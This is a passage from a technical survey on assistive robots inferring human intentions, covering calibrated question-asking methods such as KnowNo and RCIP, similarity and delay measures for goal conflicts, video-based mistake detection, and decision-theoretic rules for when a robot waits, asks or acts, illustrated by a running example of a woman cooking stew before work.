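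RCIP also calibrates how often the robot asks. KnowNo lets a designer choose the error rate and then asks as many questions as that requires. With RCIP, the designer sets one limit for errors and another for questions, and the calibration looks for settings that satisfy both:

1. List many combinations of a confidence threshold and a softmax temperature, the same kind of number that Gaus and colleagues used to correct overconfidence. The experiments used 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures.
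2. Replay 400 recorded cases with each combination. Count how often the right action is missing from the set and how often the robot would ask.
3. For each limit, calculate how likely a count this low would be if the true rate were above the limit.
4. Keep the combinations for which this probability is very small for both limits.

Suppose the limit for errors is 15%. A combination with 40 errors in 400 cases has an observed error rate of 10%. If its true rate were 15%, it would do this well only about 0.2% of the time, so it passes. A combination with 52 errors, or 13%, is also below the limit, but it fails because a combination with a true rate of 15% would do this well about 15% of the time. RCIP uses a somewhat more cautious version of this calculation. It also requires stronger evidence when it searches from more starting points, since some of the 10,000 combinations would otherwise pass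 by luck.

Sometimes the predictor is too poor for any combination to keep both errors and questions within their limits. Calibration reveals this before the robot starts work. The guarantee is also looser for tasks with several steps. A mistake can put the robot in a situation unlike any in its records, so the guaranteed limit on questions rises by the limit on errors. With a 15% limit on errors and a 30% limit on questions, the robot may ask in up to 45% of runs.

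In the main simulation, two cars started at opposite ends of a room, and five hallways, each one car wide, connected the two ends. A simulated person drove one car and chose a hallway at random without announcing it. The robot drove the other car and had to reach the far end without meeting the person in the same hallway. It could ask the person which hallway they had chosen.

| Method | Successful runs | Runs with a question |
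|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Most likely first, until the total reaches 94% | 86% | 54% |
| Ask when overall uncertainty is high | 61% | 3% |
| Never ask | 59% | 0% |

With RCIP, the robot asked for help less than half as often as with KnowNo, and its success rate was almost the same. In this test the reduction probably came mostly from adjusting the temperature, because each hallway was a separate intention and there was less scope for merging intentions than with the bins. Better predictions reduced the questions further. With a predictor that let the robot succeed in 68% of runs without help, RCIP raised the success rate to 87%, and the robot asked for help in only 4% of runs.

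RCIP reduced questions much less on real robots. When a robot arm sorted household objects using predictions from GPT-4V, RCIP succeeded in 76% of runs and asked a question in 87%, while KnowNo succeeded in 75% and asked in 98%. In a test with two arms and five bins, both methods succeeded in 75% of runs, but RCIP asked in 85% and KnowNo in 93%. People might prefer to do the sorting themselves if they have to answer a question on nearly every task.

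These results assume that the person reveals their true intention whenever the robot asks. Lidard and colleagues list this as a limitation, as well as the assumption that the person's intention comes from a finite list. A robot that asks more often depends more on the answers. If one answer in ten were wrong and each wrong answer caused a run to fail, success in the hallways would fall to about 83% for RCIP and 81% for KnowNo.

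Ana has no reason to lie, but someone who has lost track of time can still give a wrong answer. She might cheerfully say yes if the robot asks "Do you have time to make this?", while "Are you going in today?" would probably make her look at the clock.

### Successors to KnowNo and RCIP

Later systems still ask when several candidates remain, but they get the candidates and confidences from different sources. *CoFineLLM* (2025) forms its sets with KnowNo's procedure but also fine-tunes the language model that does the planning.

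*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then judges which results fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If the calibrated set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movement, and learns from the correction.

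Yuan and colleagues also changed what the set has to contain. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo's set needs to include only one of them. Theirs must include all of them, because a robot that keeps just one may be guessing at a preference the person hasn't mentioned.

Overconfidence was again a problem. When the vision-language model gave high confidence to wrong options, conformal prediction could reach its target coverage only with very large sets, so the robot asked too often. Prompting the model to reason step by step didn't solve this, and in some tests the robot asked nearly every time. A more structured prompt worked better. The model first lists what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rates how well each option fits each meaning. The resulting sets reached the target coverage of 85% with fewer questions. Asking also raised success with ambiguous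 instructions by about 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated predecessor, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials.

*PACT* replaces the calibrated threshold with a learned decision. It generates candidate intentions, scores and filters them, then does the same for the tasks each remaining intention would involve. A separate part of the model chooses whether the robot asks about the intention, asks about the task, or goes ahead. This part is trained with rewards for correct help and a penalty for questions. The robot can ask only a limited number of questions.

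The test covered ten simulated people in five homes, with twelve hourly decisions a day over several days. Versions that could ask questions generally identified intentions more consistently than versions that couldn't, especially when the person or the home changed from one day to the next. This test is closer to Ana's situation than sorting toy food is. But a designer can't choose the method's error rate in advance, as they can with KnowNo or RCIP.

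### Sets that meet their target and are still useless

A robot can reach any coverage target by keeping every candidate in the set, so coverage has to be read alongside the set's size. Heman, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Segmentation for Human-to-Robot Assembly Teleoperation*. Their system watches video of a remotely controlled robot assembling a toy car and labels each frame with one of 22 actions, such as picking up or fastening a part. They trained it on 42 demonstrations by people with a handheld gripper and then on only nine by the robot. It labelled 34% of frames correctly.

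The candidate sets were meant to contain the true action in 93% of frames and did so in 95.38%, but they held 17.41 of the 22 actions on average. Random sets of that size would contain the true action 79% of the time. The candidate sets therefore do better than chance, but a robot that has ruled out only four or five actions can hardly choose which part to hand over.

That result used a separate threshold for each action that had at least 30 calibration examples. A single threshold for all actions was even less useful, with 96.51% coverage and an average of 21.05 actions per set. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee smaller sets. A version trained only on the robot's demonstrations labelled 28% of frames correctly before correction, yet it reached almost the same coverage with 14.79 actions per set.

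Heman and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for these figures. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the frames from their 15 calibration demonstrations are far from independent. A robot that checked on Ana every second and counted each check as a new case would have the same problem.

Whether a set is too wide to act on depends on whether the candidate intentions call for conflicting actions, not just on how many there are. The robot can peel carrots if all ten candidates call for it, but two that call for opposite actions are enough to stop it. A single question can also narrow a wide set considerably. Ana would find a menu of 17 possible plans absurd, but asking her "Are you going in today?" might rule out half of them.

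### When the true intention is missing from the options

Conformal prediction selects from the model's list of intentions, so it can't add one that is missing. Suppose that on two of the nine recorded mornings Ana's true intention wasn't on the model's list, such as waiting for a plumber. The model gave these intentions no confidence, so both have a score of 1. The 8th smallest score is now 1, so the robot has to keep every intention on the list, and waiting for a plumber still isn't among them.

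Sun and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem, because the true intention was always among the possible answers. Coverage would therefore probably be lower in a home, where people regularly do things for the first time.

Xie and colleagues work out how much coverage a robot can lose this way. If the target error rate is 10% but 15% of cases involve a new intention, coverage can't exceed 85% and may be as low as 75%. In one of their examples, the next label has a 50% chance of being new even after 100 observations, so sets with a stated coverage of 90% contain the true label at most half the time.

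Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every label that hasn't appeared yet. They decide when to include it by building on Good and Turing's method, which estimates the chance of something new from how many things have appeared exactly once. Suppose the robot has recorded Ana's purpose on 60 mornings, and three purposes occurred only once: a plumber, a flight and a blood test. The estimated chance that tomorrow brings something new is 3/60, or 5%. Xie and colleagues' more cautious version adds one to both numbers, which gives 4/61, or 6.6%. If the designer allows a 5% risk of wrongly leaving out the joker, the joker stays in because 6.6% is above that limit.

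The robot can use this estimate to judge how often to expect something new, but the estimate is the same every morning. A more advanced version also uses the features of the case, so a stew at 8:15 could count as evidence for the joker. Both versions assume exchangeability, an assumption that is weakest just after a change in Ana's life, when new intentions are most likely.

KnowNo's "option not listed here" serves a similar purpose. If it is the right choice, the person tells the robot what to do instead. This only works if the language model gives that option enough confidence, and Yuan and colleagues describe how that can fail. In their example, a person asks a robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements the robot generates go to the right-hand hole. A vision-language model that only compares the options is strongly biased towards the right-hand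 hole. When the model first has to list what the person might mean, its list includes the possibility that the person is left-handed, and "none of the above" becomes a serious candidate.

Ordinary Bayesian inference can fail to show that a person's real intention is missing from the set. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to Ana going to the office and 40% to her taking a day off, and at 8:20 she carries the pot of uncooked stew out of the front door. If this action has, say, a one in a thousand chance under either intention, the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%, even though neither intention explains what she did.

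Adding "something else" with a prior of 5% changes the result. If the robot assumes that a person with an unlisted purpose would do something this odd one time in twenty, the posterior for "something else" is 72%. For example, her stove may be broken and a neighbour may have offered theirs. The weak point is the one-in-twenty figure, which the designer has to guess because a planner can't work out a sensible plan for a purpose nobody has described.

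Some systems work without a set of goals chosen in advance. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) presents one called GUIDER, which infers what the operator of a mobile robot is trying to do. The layout of a room limits where an operator can steer a robot and what they can pick up, but nothing similar limits Ana's reasons for making a stew. If "something else" remains in her candidate set, the robot has to ask an open question, such as "What's the stew for?", instead of a multiple-choice one, and be able to use whatever answer she gives.

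## Measuring the mismatch between short-term and long-term intentions

Once the robot has inferred that Ana is making a stew and has listed what she may want from the morning, it has to work out whether the two fit together. Sun and colleagues define a conflict with a simple rule. D is the difference between the long-term and short-term intentions at a given moment, and δ (delta) is a threshold. The robot reports a conflict if:

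D(long-term intention, short-term intention) > δ

How well the rule works depends on the choice of D. In the implemented system, D depends on wording. The robot compares the sentence vector of the short-term intention with those of the five predicted long-term intentions, and sends its query if the short-term intention is similar to none of them. If Ana's five include "go to work" and "get dressed" but nothing about cooking, "make a stew" triggers the query.

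Sun and colleagues give no value for δ and report no accuracy for conflict detection. Their results cover only the predictions being compared. The data has no labelled conflicts, so the experiments can't show how many real conflicts the robot would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. They claim only that the model "might help indicate potential suboptimal behavior and even mistakes".

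The list of five may also be less varied than its length suggests. The network predicts a single vector, and the paper's top-five score uses the five intentions in the person's record nearest to that vector. If the robot builds its list the same way, a prediction of "go to work" will also put similar intentions on the list, such as "leave for work" and "get ready for work". The list would then cover differences in wording but not the possibility that Ana has the day off.

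### Similar wording and compatible plans

The usual way to compare sentence vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Multiply the vectors number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. Real sentence vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The difference D can then be defined as 1 minus the similarity.

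A low similarity means that two phrases are about different things. Two plans conflict if a person can't carry out both, which is a separate matter:

| | Ana can do both | Ana can't do both |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | "Make breakfast" and "cook some eggs" | "Go to work" and "skip work" |
| Different wording | "Water the plants" and "go to work" | "Make a stew" and "go to work", at 8:15 |

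A rule based on wording gets the top left and bottom right cells right, but it raises a false alarm about the plants and misses the conflict between going to work and skipping it. Its success with the stew is partly luck. "Make a stew" and "go to work" are just as dissimilar at five in the morning, when Ana has time for both, so the rule would raise a false alarm then.

The same threshold doesn't work across models either. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentence vectors from several models on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs that people considered very dissimilar, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family of models gave 0.6 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would flag many of these pairs with most models and none with that family.

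### How sentence vectors handle negation

Cao also used a program to negate sentences and measured how far their vectors moved. Eight of nine models placed "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated nearly identical in meaning, and the ninth scored the two equally. Across the whole dataset, the negation was closer to the original than a roughly similar sentence was in 52% of cases, and closer than a very similar one in about 23%.

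Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on intentions in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*. A model should place "I want to order a pizza" closer to "I need pizza" than to "I don't want to order pizza". A Sentence-BERT model, the type that Sun and colleagues use, did so in 22.6% of cases. When the matching sentence only implied the intention, as in "I am really hungry", the figure dropped to 3.9%.

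Suppose Ana, who eats cake every night, tells the robot that she doesn't want to eat cake any more, and it stores "don't eat cake" as a long-term intention. When she takes out a plate, the robot infers "eat cake", rates the two phrases as very similar, and reports no conflict, so telling the robot her goal has made it less likely to notice when she acts against it.

The vectors do contain information about negation. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same Sentence-BERT model both an intention and its opposite to choose from, it matched negated sentences to the opposite 82% of the time. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that "not" shifts the text vectors of vision-language models in a fairly consistent direction, and concluded that the problem is how programs read the vectors. Cao improved results without retraining the models by giving more weight to the numbers in each vector that best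 distinguish a sentence from its negation.

Such corrections would help with "eat cake" and "don't eat cake". They might help less with "skip work", which expresses the opposition without a "not". They can't help with "make a stew", which conflicts with going to work because of the time each plan takes, not because the words are opposites.

### The delay to the long-term goal

A better choice of D for Ana's morning is the delay that finishing the present activity would cause:

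delay = time the activity needs − time left, or zero if there is time to spare

Suppose the stew needs 40 minutes of her attention before it can simmer by itself. At 8:15 she has 15 minutes left.

| Activity started at 8:15 | Minutes needed | Delay to an 8:30 departure |
|---|---|---|
| Watering the plants | 3 | None |
| Frying and eating an egg | 12 | None |
| Preparing the stew and leaving it to simmer | 40 | 25 minutes |
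| Staying with the stew until it is done | 120 | 105 minutes |

This measure flags the stew but not the plants, and it would not flag a stew started at five in the morning. Its threshold is also in minutes, so Ana could set it herself by telling the robot that five minutes late is fine but twenty is not. If there are several possible intentions, the robot can calculate the delay for each. The stew delays an 8:30 departure by at least 25 minutes but causes no delay if Ana has the day off.

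The robot needs a reasonable estimate of how long actions take. Sun and colleagues' model predicts the duration of each action, with average errors of 11% to 40% for their four human participants. An error of that size wouldn't matter here, since even a 24-minute job would make Ana late. Sun and colleagues mention taking duration into account when comparing intentions, but don't explain how.

The calculation has to include Ana's future actions. Inverse planning measures the extra time or effort a person has already spent, and chopping a few onions has added almost none. Until 8:30, Ana can stop chopping and still leave on time. The robot can predict a delay only if it assumes that she will finish what she has started.

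*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) presents a method for judging whether someone has given up on a goal. After each action, a planner estimates how many steps remain. The action counts against the person if that number has gone up and the action wasn't among the sensible next steps the method predicted. In the paper's example, a truck has to take a box to an airport, but the driver unloads the box where it was picked up and drives to another address. The method treats the goal as abandoned when the share of such actions exceeds a tolerance, such as 30%, or when an action makes the goal impossible. In tests on simulated planning problems, it detected nearly all the abandoned commitments.

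They describe the tolerance as a measure of patience, which the observer needs because people also depart from the best plan when they are undecided, plan badly or pursue several goals at once. The method counts steps rather than time. Chopping onions doesn't add to the steps Ana needs to reach the front door, so it wouldn't count against her. Lighting the stove would, because she then has to turn it off before she goes. A household robot would have to count minutes instead.

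Delay is a poor measure of the mismatch when an aim has no deadline. Each slice of cake sets back a diet by almost nothing, even though the slices add up. Delay also misses conflicts over resources other than time, such as using the last onions that Ana needs for Friday's dinner. Software designers treat such cases as interference between goals, the subject of *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003). To detect these conflicts, the robot would need to know what each plan uses up as well as how long it takes.

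### Actions that no known goal explains

The robot can also check whether any goal on its list explains what the person is doing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person pushes a robot arm downwards so that it carries a cup closer to the table. The robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table, so nothing on it explains the push well. The robot infers β, the number that sets how efficient it expects people to be, along with the goal, rather than fixing β in advance. If β is low for every goal, the list is probably missing something.

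Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, and starts with a 90% probability that β = 1 and a 10% probability that β = 0. Ana can take one of four actions at each step. For any given goal, one action is efficient and the other three each waste three steps. The probability that she takes a particular wasteful action is 4.3% if β = 1 and 25% if β = 0. If she takes an action that is wasteful under every known goal, the probability that β = 0 rises from 10% to 39%. A second such action raises it to 79%.

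This method can detect a purpose missing from the robot's list of goals, but not the conflict in Ana's kitchen. A day off explains the stew, so β stays high even if she has lost track of time. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a robot can mistake a missing goal for ordinary human imprecision, especially when its list is long enough for some goal to fit almost any action. It may then need to observe many more actions before it can detect that no single goal fits them all.

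Another option is to measure the distance between two probability distributions, such as the robot's beliefs before and after it sees the stew. One common measure, total variation distance, adds up the absolute changes in probability and halves the total. After the robot sees the stew, the probability of leaving at 8:30 falls from its usual 90% to 37.5%, and the other intentions gain a combined 52.5 percentage points. The changes add up to 105 points, so the distance is 52.5%.

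That is a large shift, which means the robot's expectations for the morning are out of date. But if Ana says at breakfast that she has the day off, which the robot had considered only 3% likely, the distance is 97% even though nothing is wrong. The measure also misses any conflict that the robot has come to expect. If Ana cooks too long and arrives late every Tuesday, seeing her make stew on another Tuesday will hardly change the robot's beliefs.

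Therefore, only delay directly detects a conflict when an aim has a deadline. The other two measures are more useful for checking the list of candidate intentions the robot uses to calculate delay.

### Four causes of a mismatch

Even a correctly measured conflict doesn't show that Ana has made a mistake. At least four things could have caused it:

| Cause | In Ana's kitchen | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
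| A slip | She means to leave at 8:30 and has lost track of time | Her work bag is by the door, and she hasn't looked at a clock since eight |
| A changed mind | She decided this morning to work from home | She has messaged the office, or she looks at the clock and carries on chopping |
| A new goal | A friend is coming to lunch, for the first time on a weekday | She is cooking for six, or laying a table she never uses |
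| An error by the robot | She booked the day off weeks ago, or the camera mistook leftovers for a stew | Her calendar, or a second look at the pot |

"Slip" is a loose word for what may have happened to Ana. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an unintended action, but Ana does intend to chop the onions. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes slips and lapses as departures from the current intention, and mistakes as departures from a suitable route to the goal. Losing track of time is closer to a lapse, which "slip" includes here. If Ana knows the time but thinks the stew will take ten minutes, she has made a mistake in the narrower sense, and telling her the time won't help.

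Errors by the robot get too little attention. The earlier calculation assumed that on 1.8% of mornings Ana means to leave, loses track of time and starts a stew, and that on 3% she starts one because she isn't leaving. Suppose the camera also mistakes packing lunch for starting a stew on 2% of the mornings when she is leaving and knows the time, which adds false reports on 1.7% of all mornings. When the camera reports a stew, the probability that she has lost track of time is then only 28%, with a 46% chance that she isn't leaving and a 26% chance that she is packing lunch.

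More evidence can help the robot choose between these explanations. Suppose Ana's work bag is by the door on 80% of the mornings when she means to leave and 10% of the others. If the robot sees the bag, the chance that she doesn't mean to leave falls from 46% to about 10%. The chance that she has lost track of time rises to 47%, and the chance that the camera is wrong rises to 44%. The bag can't distinguish between these two explanations because Ana means to leave in both cases, so the robot should look in the pot again.

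Knowing the person's intended destination can help more than any of this. If Ana is on a bus she often takes to visit a friend, her route looks normal unless the robot knows she meant to go home. But a robot that treats an earlier plan as fixed will mistake a change of mind for a slip.

### Detecting mistakes from video

Most recent work on detecting people's mistakes uses video from a camera the person wears while following a procedure. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) distinguishes mistake detection from detecting unusual events, because a program needs knowledge of the task to tell an acceptable variation from a mistake. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) notes that a step can look fine by itself and be wrong at that point in the sequence.

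Written instructions can supply that knowledge. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, trained a vision-language model to compare what a person does with a recipe as the video plays. The model starts with five seconds of video and extends the clip until it finds a completed step. It then names the step, marks when it began and ended, and gives it one of five labels:

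- Correct: the person followed the instruction.
- Modification: the person did the step differently, for example by sweetening tea with sugar instead of honey.
- Slip: the step failed and needs fixing, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl.
- Correction: the person repaired an earlier slip.
- Addition: the person did something that isn't in the recipe.

The test used 58 videos of people making coffee, tea, oatmeal, quesadillas and pinwheels. The model scored an F1 of 86% on modifications but only 56% on slips. It found 11 of the 19 slips, and its nine other slip labels were wrong or badly timed. Overall accuracy was 97.8%, but this overstates how well any method finds mistakes, because 621 of the 694 steps were correct. The same model without the training was 88.7% accurate and found hardly any mistakes in the right place.

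Task-specific training may matter less as general models improve. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model without such training a recording and a numbered list of steps. On videos of the same five recipes, it scored an F1 of 41%, slightly above the 39% of the best specially trained system in the comparison. On a harder set of 24 recipes, it scored 18%. The two papers calculate F1 differently, so their scores aren't comparable. This method also needs the whole recording, so its results would come too late to help Ana.

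*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) shows that a common test for live mistake detection was badly flawed. The test ended each recording at the first mistake, so the last step was always the mistake. A rule that marks two events at fixed times and labels the second one a mistake gets a perfect score without using the video.

They instead tested the systems on complete recordings and limited how often each could raise a false alarm. Their own system keeps one record of what the person has done and another of how far the task has correctly progressed. It adds mistakes only to the first record, so it evaluates the next step against what really happened.

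The table shows the share of mistakes the mismatch measure caught in a cooking dataset and in a dataset of mixed tasks with much shorter steps. The limits apply to each minute of correct work. The comparison is with the best of three rules that used only timing or position in the sequence.

| False alarms allowed per minute | Cooking: PROVIA | Cooking: best rule without video | Mixed tasks: PROVIA | Mixed tasks: best rule without video |
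|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | 84% | 83% | 21% | 14% |

The strictest limit still allows six false alarms an hour, which few people would tolerate in their kitchen. At the loosest limit, using the cooking video barely improved the results. On a third dataset, of assembly work, no system beat all three rules that didn't use the video.

All these systems look for mistakes within a task. If Ana follows her recipe perfectly at 8:15, they should label every step as correct. To catch her error, the robot would need something like instructions for her whole morning, which it would have to derive from its uncertain estimate of her long-term intentions.

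### How many alerts would be right

Because slips are rare, even a detector that catches all of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot makes 1,000 checks and 2% of them coincide with a real slip. The robot catches all 20 slips, but it also flags 20% of the 980 ordinary moments, which is 196 false alarms. Only 20 of its 216 alerts, or about 9%, are correct. At 20 checks a day, Ana would get about four alerts a day.

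Flagging fewer ordinary moments makes a large difference:

| Ordinary moments flagged | False alarms in 1,000 checks | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 9% |
| 10% | 98 | 17% |
| 5% | 49 | 29% |
| 2% | about 20 | 51% |
| 1% | about 10 | 67% |

Diary studies give a rough idea of whether 2% is realistic. In *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, 2,018 adults kept a diary for eight days and reported memory lapses on about 40% of days. With one lapse on each of those days and 20 checks a day, 2% of checks would coincide with a lapse. But that count includes failures to recall something already known, which were more common than forgetting to do something and which a robot could rarely detect. However, when 152 people recorded lapses as they happened over a week in *Everyday memory failures across adulthood* (Niedźwieńska, Sołga and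 colleagues, 2020), forgetting to do something was the most common kind and had the most serious consequences. People also can't record lapses they never notice, so the true rate is uncertain.

Mistakes are more common in the video datasets, making up 5% to 32% of the steps in the four that Wen and colleagues used. Even if a detector does well on these datasets, a larger share of its alarms would be false in a home where mistakes are rarer.

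The robot can make a larger share of its alerts correct by choosing when to check for a slip. Suppose it first calculates the delay and checks only if Ana's current activity would make her late for something she probably intends to do. If that leaves 100 of the 1,000 checks, including all 20 slips, slips account for 20% of checks instead of 2%. If the detector flags all 20 slips and 20% of the other 80 moments, it raises 16 false alarms, and 20 of its 36 alerts (56%) are correct. But it may do worse on those 80 moments than on ordinary ones, because they include mornings when Ana has changed her plans and looks the same on camera as if she had forgotten them.

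## Choosing whether to wait, ask or help

At 8:15 the robot estimates a 37.5% chance that Ana means to leave at 8:30, in which case the stew would make her at least 25 minutes late. It has to weigh the benefit of useful help against the nuisance of unwanted help. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this and describes LookOut, a program that used the rule to help people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

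### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the person wants the help. Each option has one value if they want it and another if they don't. Suppose the values are:

| Option | Person wants help | Person doesn't want help | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |

Waiting is worth 0.3 rather than 0 to someone who wants help, because they can still do the job themselves. Asking leads to the right result whether or not the person wants help, but takes some of their attention.

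As p rises, acting becomes more attractive and waiting less so. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.7p = 0.8, which gives p ≈ 0.29. Asking and acting are equally good when p = 0.80. The robot should therefore wait when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.80, and act when it is above 0.80.

If the person is busy and asking is worth only 0.6, the same calculation gives thresholds of 0.57 and 0.60, so the robot should ask only when p is between them. If asking is worth less than 0.59, it is never the best option, and the robot should switch straight from waiting to acting at p = 0.59.

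When asking isn't an option, the threshold depends on two differences. Call the harm how much worse unwanted help is than being left alone, and the benefit how much better wanted help is than having to manage without it:

threshold for acting = harm / (harm + benefit)

In the earlier example of Ana's reminder, the harm is 2 and the benefit is 10, so the threshold is 2/12, or 17%. The probability is 37.5%, which is above the threshold, so the robot should speak. If the harm were 7, the threshold would be 7/17, or 41%, and the robot should stay quiet.

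Horvitz points out that these values change with the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when someone is concentrating hard, because unwanted help is worse for them, and lower when someone is in a hurry, because going without help is worse. For example, if the table's value for waiting when the person wants help were 0 for someone in a hurry, the robot should start asking at p = 0.20.

LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold also implies how those values compare. If the robot can't ask, and Ana tells it not to act unless it is 80% sure, she is treating unwanted help as four times as bad as not getting help she wants.

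Unlike KnowNo, which asks whenever its calibrated set contains more than one option, the rule takes into account how much a question bothers the person. However, its thresholds work only if p is accurate, so an overconfident robot will act when it should ask.

### Choosing between several kinds of help

LookOut offered one service, but Ana's robot can either remind her of the time or peel carrots. The probability that she needs the reminder is 37.5%. If she wants the carrots peeled whenever she isn't leaving, the probability that she wants that help is 62.5%. If the robot applies the original thresholds to each service separately, it should ask about both, and the question "Are you going in today?" would answer both.

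If Ana is busy, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.60 lead the robot to say nothing about the time, because 37.5% is below 0.57, and to peel the carrots, because 62.5% is above 0.60. If she has lost track of time, this is the worst possible combination.

To avoid this, the robot can compare all its options together, using the average result of each over the posterior. The values for the reminder below are the same as before, and the others are further assumptions:

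| Response | Leaving, has lost track of time (37.5%) | Not leaving (62.5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind her of the time | 10 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Peel carrots | −4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Put out a lidded container | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ask, then remind or peel | 9 | 2 | 4.6 |

The question has a penalty of 1 point in both columns and is clearly the best choice. It would still beat the reminder with a penalty of up to about 3.1 points. That limit is higher than the expected regret of 1.25 calculated earlier because the robot can now do something useful whichever answer she gives.

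The container is useful whether Ana has to put the ingredients away in a hurry or stays and has leftovers. It becomes the best choice when she is hard to interrupt. If an unnecessary reminder is worth −7 points and asking a question subtracts 5, the reminder averages −0.6 and the question 0.6, while the container still averages 1.4.

Horvitz recommends this kind of modest help when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the user to pick the day. That was less helpful than a correct guess, but the user had nothing to undo.

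### When to speak

Even a correct offer of help can come at a bad moment. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent reading an email before they opened the scheduling service themselves. Reading time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for the longest messages. LookOut used this curve to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also learn a separate curve for each user, or wait for a fixed time that the user chose.

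When LookOut asked a question and got no answer, it apologised and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted the service, or if it detected signs of thinking, such as "hmm".

A user who missed LookOut's offer could click its icon later, but Ana's reminder loses value with time. Suppose it is worth 10 at 8:15 if she needs it, and that its value falls steadily to zero by 8:30. An unnecessary reminder is still worth −2. By 8:25 a useful reminder is worth only 3.3, so the probability of need that justifies giving it has risen from 17% to 37.5%. If the robot has learned nothing new by then, 8:25 is the last time a reminder is worthwhile.

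Waiting can still be sensible if Ana is likely to reveal her plans. By 8:18 the reminder is worth 8. If the robot were certain to know her plans by then, waiting would be worth 0.375 × 8 = 3.0, compared with 2.5 for speaking at once. If the chance that she will reveal them is only even, waiting is worth about 2.4, so the robot should speak at once. Asking at 8:15 is better than waiting or speaking at once, unless the question would bother her a great deal.

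### Hidden-goal decision problems

These calculations cover a single choice, but a robot makes many choices, and each can affect the next. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes the whole sequence as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions over time. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and the penalty for taking each action in each situation. In the hidden-goal version, the assistant can see what the person does but not what they are trying to achieve.

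The best plan for the robot would specify what to do after every possible sequence of events. If Ana can do four things at each step, there are more than a million possible sequences after ten steps. The plan would also have to account for the robot's own actions, since asking a question now may allow it to help better later.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best action is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so in practice assistants use approximations. Fern and colleagues tested their approach with people in two game-like environments and in a search for folders on a computer. In all three, the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort with modest computation.

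Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, use an approximation called hindsight optimization. For each goal, the robot works out how good each action would be if it learned the person's goal immediately afterwards. It then averages the results:

value of an action = Σ P(goal) × value of the action if that is the goal

This is much easier to compute, because the robot solves a separate problem for each goal and never has to plan for its own future uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the same approximation in their assistant that combines actions and language. Puig and colleagues' household helper also averages over the possible goals, and subtracts a penalty for each action it takes.

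The weakness of hindsight optimization is that it assumes the robot will soon know the person's goal, so the robot never acts just to find it out. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable when a person is steering a robot arm, because each joystick movement provides new evidence. They also cite research suggesting that people get frustrated when a system keeps consulting them.

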